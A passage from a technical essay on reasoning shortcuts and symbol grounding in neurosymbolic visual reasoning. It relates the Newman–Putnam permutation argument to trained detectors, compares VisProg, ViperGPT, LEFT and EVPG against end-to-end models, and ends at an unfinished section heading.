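Processing the parts of an input separately was the most effective remedy when the training data were complete. It reduced the number of readings for digit sums from about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to 1. But it doesn't make up for combinations missing from the training data, so the 36 readings in MNIST-EvenOdd remain. It also requires an input that divides into parts. Pictures of digits come already divided. In NS-CL the object detector divides the image into objects, but the separation is incomplete because the system adds features of the whole image to each object. Colour and shape are harder still to separate, because the network has to recognise both from the same pixels.

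Reconstruction adds a second network that has to rebuild the image from the predicted concepts and extra variables for details such as handwriting style. This penalises groundings that merge different concepts, because if the first network labels both 4 and 6 as 5, the second lacks the information to draw the right digit. In MNIST-EvenOdd, only two of the 36 readings keep all ten digits distinct. One is correct, and the other swaps each digit with the one five places away. Reconstruction can't exclude this swap, because the second network can draw a 9 whenever the first outputs a 4. In the experiment, reconstruction alone did not improve digit recognition, and rebuilding a photograph is much harder than rebuilding a digit.

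An entropy term rewards the network for using all concept values about equally often. It penalizes a network that never reports pedestrians, but it has no effect on the bit flip, which uses 0 and 1 equally often if both are equally common. When some values are rare, the term can also push the network to report them too often. On the driving scenes, it raised the concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 without lowering the score for actions. The overview notes that no formal result shows that the term reduces the number of shortcuts.

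A designer can sometimes edit the rules. For example, adding the rule that a red light and a green light can't both be on prevents the network from reporting a red light when a pedestrian stands beside a green one. This works only if the training images include such scenes and the network recognises green lights. The designer can't change the rule for digit sums, because the system would then no longer add.

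Designers can estimate the number of shortcuts before training. The tool countrss turns the conditions of the counting theorem into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. It assumes that the network processes concepts separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

### Using disagreement to find undetermined concepts

Even when a designer can't exclude every shortcut, it helps to know which concepts the training answers leave undetermined. One way to find out is to train several networks from different starting points until each gives accurate answers, then compare the concepts they output. If only one grounding fits the answers, every network that fits them perfectly must have learned it. If many groundings fit, the networks will probably learn different ones.

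To measure the disagreement, one averages the networks' probabilities for each combination of concepts and computes the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\,\log_2 \bar p(c),$$

where $\bar p(c)$ is the average probability of the combination $c$. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light. One network correctly reports only a pedestrian, and another reports only a red light. Each combination has an average probability of one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. On an empty road both networks report neither concept, and the entropy is 0. A user can therefore see that the reason for stopping is uncertain even though both networks lead to the same action. Marconato and colleagues name BEARS (2024) as a method that relies on this measure and needs no concept labels.

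A single network often can't express this uncertainty, because many systems score each concept independently. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each get an independent score of 0.5, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.75. Training on correct actions penalises this and pushes the network towards a high score for at least one concept, which may be the wrong one. An ensemble avoids the problem by running the program separately for each network and averaging the answers. In the example, both networks lead to "stop", so the average probability of stopping is 1.

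The networks may all have learned the same shortcut, so their agreement doesn't prove that a grounding is correct. When they disagree, someone still has to label some examples to find out which network is right, but the entropy shows which concepts most need labels.

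## Whether logical structure can fix reference

A scene with unequal numbers of red cubes and green spheres can reveal that a network has swapped the two. Philosophers have described a more general swap that no such scene can reveal. They use it to ask whether a word's place in a body of true sentences is enough to determine its *reference*, the relation between the word and the things it stands for. For a visual program, the corresponding question is whether the executor's rules and a supply of correct answers can determine which objects "red" applies to.

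### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the unperceived parts of the world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains structure with a group of people, some of whom know one another. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots whenever the two people are acquainted, the drawing and the group have the same structure, although dots and people have nothing else in common.

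Newman objected that knowledge of this kind amounts to almost nothing. Russell himself defined a relation as a set of pairs (or longer sequences), so in any collection with enough members one can choose pairs that produce whatever structure one likes. The claim that the world has a certain structure under *some* relation therefore implies only that the world contains the right number of things.

The same happens to the formula for "there is a red cube left of a sphere" if one replaces Red, Cube and Sphere with "some property" and LeftOf with "some relation". The resulting sentence is true of three identical grey balls. It is even true of a single ball, since the formula allows all three properties to apply to the same ball and the relation to hold between the ball and itself.

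A defender of Russell could reply that an arbitrary list of pairs is not a real relation. Newman imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, with a linked to each of the others and no links among those three. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" produces this structure, and it is more than a list. The defender would have to dismiss it as trivial, but Newman saw no way to judge the importance of relations when all we know is which things they connect. He concluded that Russell needed direct knowledge of at least one relation. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* instead defends taking relations "in intension", roughly as conditions that pairs can meet rather than as sets of pairs.

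### The permutation argument

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) applied this kind of argument to whole languages, including words for ordinary things such as cats. Much of his paper relies on a theorem about infinite domains, but in *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) points out that a nearly trivial fact is enough. The argument then runs as follows.

1. An interpretation of our words is correct if it makes our whole theory of the world true. Nothing else restricts it.
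2. Take a correct interpretation, shuffle the objects, and change the extension of every predicate to match.
3. Every complete sentence keeps its truth value, so the new interpretation also makes the whole theory true.
4. The new interpretation is therefore correct too, even if "cat" now applies to dogs.

The scene with a red cube *a*, a blue sphere *b* and a green cube *c* is small enough to check by hand. Let the shuffle send *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

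| Predicate | Intended extension | Shuffled extension |
|---|---|---|
| Red | *a* | *b* |
| Cube | *a*, *c* | *a*, *b* |
| Sphere | *b* | *c* |
| LeftOf | (*a*, *b*), (*a*, *c*), (*b*, *c*) | (*b*, *c*), (*b*, *a*), (*c*, *a*) |

With the shuffled extensions, the program for the red cube first finds the "sphere" *c*. It then finds *b*, the only thing "left of" *c*, keeps it as a "cube" and as "red", and returns true. Each step after Scene produces the wrong object but the right number of objects. The answer to the question about a green cube is still no, because the shuffled Green applies only to *a*, which is not "left of" *c*.

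The result holds for every program. Filter returns the common members of two sets, and shuffling both sets first gives the same set as shuffling their common members afterwards. The same is true of Relate. Exist and Count depend only on the size of a set, which a shuffle doesn't change. Answers that name a colour don't change either. When asked for the colour of the sphere, the executor picks out *c*, to which the shuffled Blue applies, and returns "blue".

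Adding names to the language doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* uses three true sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. A child takes "Bolt" to mean Gatlin, "Powell" to mean Bolt and "Gatlin" to mean Powell. She also thinks "Jamaican" describes the runners in the outside and middle lanes, who are Gatlin and Bolt. All three sentences are still true as she understands them.

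PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam found the conclusion that "cat" might refer to dogs absurd, and took it to refute metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passes every possible test might still be false. He eventually rejected the argument himself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. The mathematics in steps 2 and 3 is sound, so the replies below concern the first premise.

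### What correct answers leave open

A complete set of correct answers about this picture still rules out all but six of the 262,144 interpretations of Red, Cube, Sphere and LeftOf. These six correspond to the six ways to shuffle three objects, counting the one that leaves everything in place. Each shuffle gives a different interpretation because LeftOf puts the objects in an order, and no other interpretation makes exactly the same sentences of the logic true as the intended one. In all six there are two cubes, one of them red, and the red one is left of the sphere, but the interpretations differ in which object in the picture is the red cube, which is the other cube and which is the sphere.

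Someone who knows the predicates only by their place in the rules, and has no answers, can't rule out any of the 262,144 interpretations. With ten objects, even a complete set of answers can leave as many as 3,628,800 interpretations.

Questions that require pointing remove the remaining ambiguity. If the system has to mark the red object, only the two shuffles that leave *a* in place remain possible. If it also has to mark the sphere, only the intended interpretation remains. The boxes that experts drew to test module networks mark objects in this way, but NS-CL's training answers, which are words and numbers, never do.

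Putnam allows for evidence of this kind. He supposes that observation settles which observable things "red" applies to, and notes that this leaves open which other things it applies to. Labels likewise settle which labelled objects Red applies to, but something else has to determine what it applies to in unlabelled pictures.

### One network for every picture

Putnam extended his argument to computers, although he, Newman and Lewis were not writing about image classifiers. Cognitive psychologists at the time modelled the brain as a computer with an internal language called "mentalese". A program for using such a language refers only to what is inside the computer, so Putnam asked how its predicates could ever apply to things outside. The same question applies to an executor, because Filter handles lists and scores, and nothing in its code connects them with cubes. In a visual program, the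 detectors have to make that connection. Putnam granted that a brain might have devices that convert information from the environment into internal symbols, but he denied that a better description of those devices would explain how the symbols get a definite reference.

Putnam did not apply his permutation argument to trained detectors, and the comparison is imperfect. A permutation can differ from picture to picture, but a network uses the same weights for every picture, so it would have to memorise the pictures to reproduce most ways of choosing a permutation for each one.

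The shuffle in the table follows a simple rule. Red applies to an object if the next object to the left is red or, for the leftmost object, if the rightmost one is. If a network computed every predicate in this displaced way, the system would answer every question correctly in every scene, including kinds of scene that were not in its training data. Further questions could not remove this reasoning shortcut unless some of them required pointing.

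Training is very unlikely to produce such a network. It would have to find the objects, put them in order and classify each by its neighbour's appearance, even though using each object's own pixels would give the same answers more simply. The wiring can also make the displaced reading impossible, since a network that receives only the pixels in an object's box can't use the neighbour's colour. NS-CL's networks also receive features of the whole image, so its wiring makes the displaced reading harder to learn but not impossible.

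### Causal theories and "just more theory"

Many philosophers reject the first premise because they think reference also depends on causes. Saul Kripke and Putnam himself had proposed that speakers preserve a word's reference by intending to use it as earlier speakers did. In another version, a word refers to the main source of the beliefs that people express with it. Putnam answered that offering such an account is "just adding more theory", because the word "causes" needs an interpretation too, and a shuffle can reinterpret it along with everything else.

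Lewis replied that stating a constraint is different from conforming to it. If reference depends on causes, a correct interpretation has to respect the actual causal connections, not just make the sentence "reference depends on causes" true. This holds whether or not anyone has a theory of those connections.

Detectors illustrate this distinction, although Lewis doesn't discuss them. Suppose a designer tries to exclude the displaced reading by adding rules to the executor, such as "nothing is both red and blue" or "if *x* is left of *y*, then *y* is right of *x*". The displaced predicates satisfy every such rule that the intended predicates satisfy, so the rules are just more theory and don't exclude the displaced reading. If the designer instead restricts each property network's input to the object's own pixels, the network can't compute the displaced reading, and no rule in the program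 has to mention pixels.

A causal account must also specify which causes count. Light from a red cube makes the network for Red fire, but if the network is poor, so does light from an orange cube. If every cause counted, "red" would refer to orange things as well, and the network could never be wrong.

Computer-generated training scenes add another difficulty, because no real cube helps produce them. Lewis considers a similar case from Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, in which a brain in a vat gets all its experiences from a computer. On a causal theory, the brain's word "Vienna" refers to part of the computer program, not to the city. By the same reasoning, "cube" in a system trained only on CLEVR would refer to something in the rendering software.

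A designer can avoid that conclusion by relying on the chain of speakers instead. The people who wrote CLEVR's questions used "cube" as other English speakers do, and the word in the program gets its meaning from them. But on this view the network contributes nothing to the word's reference, and someone has to test separately whether it fires on cubes.

### Natural properties and easy features

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he credits to G. H. Merrill. On this view, there are countless classes of things, but only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature, and the rest are arbitrary. Those few are more "eligible" to be what a word refers to. A correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with choosing eligible classes. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, a later paper with the same main title, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because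 it treats classes as real and divides them into arbitrary and natural ones. Lewis reports that Putnam found such talk "spooky".

Eligibility comes in degrees. The fundamental properties of physics rank highest, and other classes rank lower the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from those properties. Lewis's examples, from most to least eligible, are silver things, metal things, green things and "grue" things. Grue is a property invented by philosophers that combines green and blue according to when an object is first examined.

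In a trained detector, the nearest counterpart to Lewis's ranking is that training tends to find some functions more easily than others. The displaced reading of Red does badly by both standards because its definition contains the ordinary one and adds a step. But the two standards can disagree, since Lewis's ranking starts from physics and a network starts from pixels. Colour, for example, ranks fairly low for Lewis but is probably among the easiest properties to compute from an image.

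A feature that is easy to learn may also not be the one the designer meant. If every cube in training was blue, a network for Cube may learn to respond to colour. Lewis's constraint is supposed to favour the right interpretation because it reflects how the world is. The tendencies of training also narrow down the possible groundings, but a designer has no comparable reason to expect them to favour the right one.

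### Replacing "red" with "P17"

Marconato and colleagues, citing Harnad (1990), use *symbol grounding* for the problem of connecting perceptual data with abstract concepts. They observe that people are likely to assume a predicate means what its name suggests, because in ordinary logic programming it does. Their example is a program that adds two digits, with ten predicates for the left digit and ten for the right. A trained network might use the left-digit predicates for the right digit and vice versa, and all the sums would still be correct.

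We can test how much of a program's apparent meaning comes from its names by removing them. If we replace "red" with "P17" in the questions, programs and answers, and give every other concept word its own code, the rules still show that P17 is a property of single objects and belongs to the same attribute as seven other codes. They don't distinguish P17 from those seven, because they fit all 40,320 ways of matching the eight codes to eight colours equally well.

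The trained network provides the missing information. Anyone who looks at the objects P17 fires on in a few hundred varied pictures will probably see that they are red, or red and shiny, or that a few of them are orange. This works whatever P17 is called, but someone who reads "red" in the program may not think to look.

The same assumption can undermine a formal proof. Suppose an engineer proves that a car's rules always make it stop when the predicate "pedestrian" is true. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong grounding makes such proofs untrustworthy. If the network for "pedestrian" never detects one, the proof is still valid, but it gives no assurance that the car will stop for people on the road.

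To conclude that P17 means "red", an observer has to compare the network's behaviour with their own use of the word. The observer is in a much better position than someone facing Putnam's original problem, because Putnam's argument reinterprets every word at once and leaves none with a settled reference in which to state the right interpretation. Lewis contrasts this with adding a few terms to a language that already works, as when a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. Similarly, the observer can use all of English to check directly whether P17 applies to red things. Putnam ends his paper with a similar thought, that an interpretation on which "cat" applies to dogs is unintended simply because we don't intend the word that way.

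The comparison can only be as precise as people's use of "red". Lewis accepts that a term may have several about equally good candidate referents, and "red" is surely such a term. Even a network that matches the annotators on every CLEVR object may differ from them on photographs, where people also use "red" for hair, wine and brick.

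## Programs written by language models over pretrained detectors

Renaming Red to P17 everywhere in NS-CL changes nothing, because the name only selects a learned vector. The name matters in VisProg and ViperGPT, because their programs pass the word "red" as text to a vision model that learned how people use the word from captioned pictures. If a program passed "P17" instead, the model's output would be more or less arbitrary, because its training data never paired that string with anything red.

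These systems replace both learned parts of NS-CL. They use a language model instead of the trained parser, and pretrained vision models instead of the detectors that NS-CL trained from answers. None of these models is trained further for the task.

### VisProg

Gupta and Kembhavi prompt GPT-3 with several instructions, each paired with a hand-written program, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 continues the text with a program for that instruction. For GQA, they wrote programs for 31 questions and put up to 24 of them in a prompt. The modules have plain English names, such as Select and Replace, so that GPT-3 can infer what each one does.

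VisProg has twenty modules. These are the main ones, with what computes each.

| Module | Task | Computed by |
|---|---|---|
| Loc | find boxes for a phrase | OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector |
| Vqa | answer a question about a picture or crop | ViLT |
| Select, Classify | match regions with phrases | CLIP |
| FaceDet | find faces | DSFD |
| Seg | divide the picture into regions | MaskFormer |
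| Replace | paint in new content | Stable Diffusion |
| List | list facts, such as the characters of a TV show | GPT-3 |
| Crop, CropRight, Count, Eval | cut, count, evaluate an expression | ordinary code |

One of the example questions asks for the colour of the curtain to the right of the mirror. Loc receives the photograph and the word "mirror" and returns a box. CropRight crops the photograph to the part right of that box. Vqa receives this crop with the question "What color is the curtain?", and its reply is the answer. No step checks that the crop contains a curtain. If it doesn't, ViLT will probably name a colour anyway, whereas an executor like NS-VQA's would get an empty set and have nothing to query.

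On a sample of GQA questions, VisProg scored 50.5%, while ViLT, given the original questions directly, scored 47.8%. VisProg's score came from a majority vote over five runs with different examples in the prompt. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, and one with a hand-picked set scored 50.0%, so breaking up the question helped little unless the examples were good. On NLVR2's statements about pairs of photographs, VisProg scored 62.4% without training on such pairs, while a version of ViLT trained for that task scored 76.3%. These results date from 2022, and all the models in the table now have stronger successors.

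### ViperGPT

Surís and colleagues used Codex, a language model for code, to write Python. The prompt describes a class called ImagePatch, which holds a crop of the picture and its coordinates. For each function, the prompt gives the name, input and output types, a short explanation and some examples, but not the function's code or any model it calls.

| Function | Task | Computed by |
|---|---|---|
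| find, exists | locate a phrase, or check that it is present | GLIP |
| verify_property, best_image_match, best_text_match | compare crops with phrases | X-VLM |
| compute_depth | estimate distance from the camera | MiDaS |
| simple_query | answer a question about a crop | BLIP-2 |
| llm_query, select_answer | answer from text alone | GPT-3 |
| distance, crop, sorting, arithmetic | handle coordinates, lists and numbers | Python |

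For a picture of two children and eight muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the generated program amounts to this:

```
muffins = picture.find("muffin")
kids = picture.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

GLIP finds eight muffins and two children, and Python returns 4. Codex translated "fair" into division, so no vision model had to learn what the word means. The double slash discards any remainder, so nine muffins would also give 4, and if GLIP found no children the program would crash.

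The table gives accuracy in percent from the 2023 paper. "Zero-shot" means without training on the task.

| Benchmark | ViperGPT | Best other zero-shot system listed | Best trained system listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (find the object described) | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| RefCOCO+ (the same, without spatial words) | 67.0 | 60.5 | 91.7 |
| GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA (needs outside knowledge) | 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |
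| NExT-QA (questions about videos) | 60.0 | – | 63.1 |

These figures come from different sets of functions, because Surís and colleagues gave Codex only those they judged useful for each benchmark. On RefCOCO, Codex had no simple_query, so no model could answer a whole question in one call. GLIP alone scored 55.0% there, so the other 17 points came from combining it with X-VLM, MiDaS and Python. This is good evidence that composition can help, although X-VLM had already received extra training on MSCOCO, the source of RefCOCO's photographs. On OK-VQA, by contrast, the only calls available were simple_query and llm_query, which both send a free-form question to a network.

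### What Python fixes

Python fixes what `not`, `and`, `len` and `sort` do, and training doesn't change them. The guarantee for a fixed executor therefore also holds here, with the detector calls as its primitives. Python doesn't check whether the calls return the right values, though a value of the wrong type may raise an error. If `find("muffin")` returns a list of boxes around cupcakes, Python accepts it just as it would accept a list of boxes around muffins.

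Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true in the sense that the interpreter computes the answer only from the intermediate values. Module-wise faithfulness is a different property, and establishing it requires testing GLIP or BLIP-2.

Python also doesn't define what many English words mean, so the examples in the prompt supply some of the definitions that a DSL's designer would otherwise write. For "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?", the example program uses the first man the detector returns, even if there are several. It answers yes if the centre of any backpack is further right in the picture than the centre of the man. "Right" therefore means the viewer's right, and a backpack across the street would count. If the detector finds no man, the program sends the whole question to BLIP-2.

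Another example looks for a black cup on top of a table. It accepts a cup whose centre is higher than the table's, treats the whole picture as the table if it finds no table, and returns the first cup it found if none is high enough. NS-CL has a fixed rule for what happens when "the sphere" is ambiguous, whereas ViperGPT's examples illustrate a policy that each program Codex writes may or may not follow.

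### A separate predicate for every phrase

NS-CL had a fixed list of concept words, whereas an *open-vocabulary detector* accepts any phrase and returns matching regions. It learns to match phrases to regions by pretraining on large collections of images paired with text, so nobody has to list "muffin" in advance or collect questions about muffins.

Pretraining also provides evidence that final answers don't. GLIP's training connects phrases with regions of a picture, which is close to pointing. It would therefore penalise the displaced reading of "red", which no question in NS-CL's training could expose. But the pretrained grounding reflects the captions used in training, including their mistakes.

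Detectors that accept any phrase can give logically inconsistent answers. In NS-CL, `Filter(Red, Filter(Cube, Scene))` can only return objects that `Filter(Cube, Scene)` also returns. With a detector that takes strings, however, `exists("red cube")` and `exists("cube")` are separate runs of a network, and nothing in Python prevents the first from returning true and the second false on the same picture. `find("sofa")` and `find("couch")` may also return different boxes, even if the user means the same thing by both words.

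Passing whole phrases to the detector also increases the number of things to test. Eight colours and three shapes make eleven predicates if a program applies them one at a time, but 24 if it passes phrases such as "red cube". A good detector may handle nearly all of these phrases correctly, but correct results on "red" and "cube" no longer imply correct results on "red cube".

### "Without" in the code or in the string

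Two programs can express the same request and leave very different amounts of its meaning to a network. To find people who have no hat, one can write

```
people = picture.find("person")
answer = [p for p in people if not p.exists("hat")]
```

or simply

```
answer = picture.find("person without a hat")
```

In the longer program, Python computes the "not", so everyone the detector finds is either in the answer or among the people with hats, but not both. In the shorter program, "without" is just a word in the string passed to the detector. If the detector responds mainly to "person" and "hat", it will return exactly the people the request excludes, and a reader won't be able to find the mistake in any line of the program.

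The longer program can still be wrong. It treats a hat anywhere in a person's box as that person's hat, so it rejects someone who holds a hat or stands in front of a hat stand. Because of the negation, a missed hat also adds someone to the result who should have been left out. If ten of twenty people wear hats and the detector finds eight of the hats, the program returns twelve people, two of them in hats. Unlike the shorter program's errors, these come from two simple calls, and someone can test how well the detector finds people and hats without considering negation.

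ViperGPT's prompt includes examples that handle negation and spatial relations in code and examples that leave them to a pretrained model. For "Which kind of animal is not eating?", the example program checks each animal with `not` and `verify_property`. If every animal seems to be eating, it passes the original question, including the word "not", to BLIP-2. For "What is in front of the horse?", a comment in the prompt says that questions with relations such as "near" or "behind" should go directly to `simple_query`. The backpack example, however, computes "to the right of" from coordinates. Whether a generated program defines a relation in readable code therefore depends on which example Codex imitates.

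The same choice arises in later work with VisProg. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tuned the vision models that VisProg calls and rewrote several of the original prompt examples.

| Sentence | Program by Gupta and Kembhavi | Program by Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the traffic cone have white color? | asks for the cone's colour and compares the reply with "white" in code | asks the network the whole question about a crop |
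| At least seven wine bottles are in the left image | detects bottles and counts the boxes in code | asks the network how many bottles there are |
| One dog is laying down | detects "dog laying down" in each image, counts boxes and adds | asks how many dogs are lying down in each image and adds |

Both columns contain easy-to-read VisProg programs. In the middle column, code does the counting, while in the right column a network counts and code only adds or compares the results. Expressing more of a question in code doesn't always improve the result. For an orange cone with white stripes, ViLT may output "orange", and the comparison with "white" then gives the wrong answer. A network given the whole question has at least a chance of taking the stripes into account.

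### The general question-answering call

Taken to its limit, this leaves nothing for the code to do:

```
answer = picture.simple_query(question)
```

A *general question-answering call* sends a free-form question and an image to an end-to-end model and returns its reply. A program that consists of one such call only passes the question to that model and returns its answer. The guarantee still applies, but only in the form that the program's answer is right if BLIP-2's answer is right. Everything that Andreas, Klein and Levine left inside their black box is again inside a black box. The extract-answer module let programs for text bypass their other steps in the same way.

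ViperGPT's programs for OK-VQA leave almost everything to the pretrained models they call. In one example, where the question is who is famous for allegedly doing "this" in a lightning storm, the code only joins strings and passes them on. It queries BLIP-2 for what is being done, inserts the reply into a question for GPT-3, and separately sends the original question to BLIP-2. Another function then selects an answer from the two guesses.

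In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) measured how much of ViperGPT's performance comes from BLIP-2. They gave Codex the same full set of functions for every benchmark, then tested it without simple_query and with only simple_query. The table gives percentages. In the first four columns, the systems answered freely and a language model judged whether each answer was correct. In the last two, the systems chose from a list.

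| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, choice | ScienceQA, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |

(The last row shows the better of two prompts for each benchmark.)

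With all its functions, ViperGPT did slightly better than BLIP-2 on GQA and slightly worse on the other three free-answer benchmarks. When BLIP-2 was its only function, it kept 95% of its free-answer performance on average. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that its programs then often consisted of a single call, which makes much of this result a second measurement of BLIP-2. The other functions helped more on GQA, whose questions are the most compositional of the four, adding almost five points.

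Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the gains in the original ViperGPT paper to the choice of functions for each task. Under the benchmarks' scoring rules, ViperGPT led BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 points on GQA and OK-VQA with chosen functions, but trailed it by 0.8 with the full set. The 8.7-point lead is somewhat too high because it compares ViperGPT's published scores with a new run of BLIP-2 that scored 3 to 5 points below BLIP-2's published results. Against those published results, the lead was 3.4 points on GQA and 6.0 on OK-VQA. The task-specific prompts weren't public, so the lead may have disappeared with the full set partly because good examples were missing.

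Khandelwal and colleagues also found that ViperGPT kept 84% of its free-answer performance without BLIP-2, and they infer that the remaining modules can make up for the loss. This conclusion needs more caution because the figure depends on the language model that judged the answers. Under OK-VQA's own rule, which looks for matches with answers that people gave, the score fell from 37.2 to 7.7, and on A-OKVQA it fell from 39.5 to 4.9. They checked the judge by hand and found it right in 93% of its disagreements with the old rules. But the systems in that check all included BLIP-2, so the judge may have been too generous to vague answers from programs without it.

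We also can't learn much about programs from the large gain on A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions. BLIP-2 scored 63.5% when it answered freely and 26.2% when it had to choose from the given options. It picked the option with the highest probability as text, which apparently worked badly. ViperGPT instead produced an answer and used a language model to find the closest option.

The researchers also tested a method without code, Successive Prompting, in which a language model generates English questions for BLIP-2 one at a time and determines when there is enough information to answer. It scored 47.7% on GQA, about the same as programs restricted to BLIP-2, and 64.6% on ScienceQA, 17 points better than those programs. It did worse than them on the other free-answer benchmarks. Breaking a question into parts can therefore help even when no part of the system has fixed semantics, so an improvement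 from decomposition does not by itself show that the symbolic rules contributed.

Results have since shifted further in favour of asking the model directly in a single call. In 2022, VisProg scored 2.7 points more on GQA than the question-answering model inside it. Wan and colleagues report that InternVL1.5, a newer model with about two billion parameters, scored 63.2% on GQA when it received the questions directly and 56.3% when VisProg's programs called it. The tests used different questions and different language models to write the programs, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, cutting up an image removes context, which hurts a model more if it can use that context.

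### Fixed logic with trainable groundings

The pretrained models in VisProg and ViperGPT mostly handle photographs. In *What's Left?*, Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2023) point out that good pretrained models are scarce for 3D scans, recordings of human movement and robot actions, and that the existing systems can't learn from new data because gradients don't pass through their executors. In their system, LEFT, a language model writes the programs, and a soft executor like that of NS-CL runs them using trained detectors.

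GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into first-order logic. "The blue sphere" becomes $\iota x.\,\text{blue}(x) \wedge \text{sphere}(x)$, where ι means "the object such that". The executor has a fixed function for each logical symbol, and most of these functions work as in NS-CL. Two counts $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal with probability

$$\sigma\big(8\,(0.25 - |s_1 - s_2|)\big),$$

which gives 0.88 when they match exactly and 0.002 when they differ by one. These functions are the same for photographs, 3D scenes, movements and robots.

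When GPT-3.5 uses a new concept word, LEFT creates a small network for it and trains that network on data from the domain. The network scores single objects for a property such as "sphere" and pairs of objects for a relation such as "left". "Left" can therefore be grounded differently in photographs and in robot actions while the logic around it stays the same. Hsu and colleagues report that LEFT did better than end-to-end networks built for the individual tasks and about as well as earlier symbolic systems, which needed a hand-written DSL for each domain. It also handled three kinds of task it was not trained on.

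LEFT restores the guarantee that a blue sphere is a sphere, provided GPT-3.5 writes "blue" and "sphere" as separate predicates. If GPT-3.5 wrote a single predicate for "person without a hat", LEFT would create one network for the whole phrase, and the logic would again not handle the negation. "Sofa" and "couch" would also get separate networks. Because LEFT learns the groundings from the task, the meaning of a word that occurs in few training examples is only weakly constrained.

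A language model can also extend an interface by defining new functions. It might define `bareheaded(person)` as "no hat in this person's box" and use the function in later programs. Such a function adds no grounding, because it can be expanded into the calls it contains. Its reliability depends entirely on those calls and the rule that combines them. If its body is a single `simple_query`, calling the function only sends a question to BLIP-2 under a new name.

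### Training the vision models from final answers

Wan and colleagues kept VisProg's programs and trained the pretrained models behind Loc and Vqa, using only the final answers to GQA questions and similar tasks. Their method is called EVPG. Ordinary VisProg keeps the best box and the most probable reply at each step and discards the rest, so a small change in a network usually has no effect on the answer. EVPG keeps all the candidates with their probabilities. If the detector gives box $k$ the probability $p_k$, the probability of reply $a$ is

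$$P(a) = \sum_k p_k \, P(a \mid \text{crop } k).$$

The executor then combines the networks' output probabilities, multiplying them for "and" and, for "or", subtracting from 1 the probability that both parts are false. This gives a probability for each final answer, and gradient descent can adjust the networks to raise the probability of the correct one.

An NLVR2 example from the paper shows the arithmetic. The statement describes a laptop that stands like a tent, with an image on its outward-facing screen. The program queries the tent position and the screen in each photograph, then combines the answers.

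| Question | "Yes" before training | "Yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Left photograph: a laptop like a tent? | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Right photograph: a laptop like a tent? | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Left photograph: an image on the screen? | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Right photograph: an image on the screen? | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Tent in either photograph | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Screen image in either photograph | 0.95 | 0.93 |
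| Whole statement | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The statement is true, so training corrected the answer. The program is still slightly wrong, because it never requires both descriptions to fit the same object. It would also accept a tent-like laptop on the left and a different laptop with a lit screen on the right. In a logical formula, a shared variable would ensure that both descriptions apply to the same object.

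Multiplying probabilities assumes independence here too, and some programs violate that assumption. One example program in the prompt runs two queries on the same crop, one to check whether the person holds a guitar and one to find what the person is doing. If the first answer is yes, the program returns the second. Suppose the detector gives probability 0.5 to a box around a seated guitarist and 0.5 to a box around a standing bystander. Whenever the first answer is yes, the crop shows the guitarist, so this branch should return "sitting" with probability 0.5 and never return "standing". Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25 for each. The paper describes its inference as exact, but it is exact only when no uncertain box affects more than one answer.

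As in NS-CL, training starts with short programs. The first stage uses programs with at most one call to a vision model, and the fourth allows up to four. Without this order, the gain on GQA fell from 3.7 points to 2.3. The main results, in percent, are as follows.

| Question-answering model | GQA | NLVR2 | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, before and after | 51.0 → 54.7 | 73.6 → 81.2 | 44.9 → 64.9 |
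| InternVL1.5, before and after | 56.3 → 58.9 | 78.2 → 80.5 | 40.6 → 85.1 |

Better perception probably explains only part of the 44.5-point gain on Open Images. When InternVL1.5 was trained on GQA and tested on Open Images, it gained just 4.1 points, so most of the larger gain seems to be specific to Open Images, perhaps to the wording of its answers. On GQA, even the tuned program scored below the 63.2% that InternVL1.5 reached by answering directly without tuning.

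Wan and colleagues inspected 100 cases from each dataset and concluded that most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that accuracy on GQA before tuning was 56.2% with a newer detector and InternVL3, no higher than with the older pair. Surís and colleagues had expected improvements in any module to carry over directly to the whole system. Either the newer models were no better on these crops, or programs that look correct to a reader still discard something the models need.

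### How answer training reopens the grounding problem

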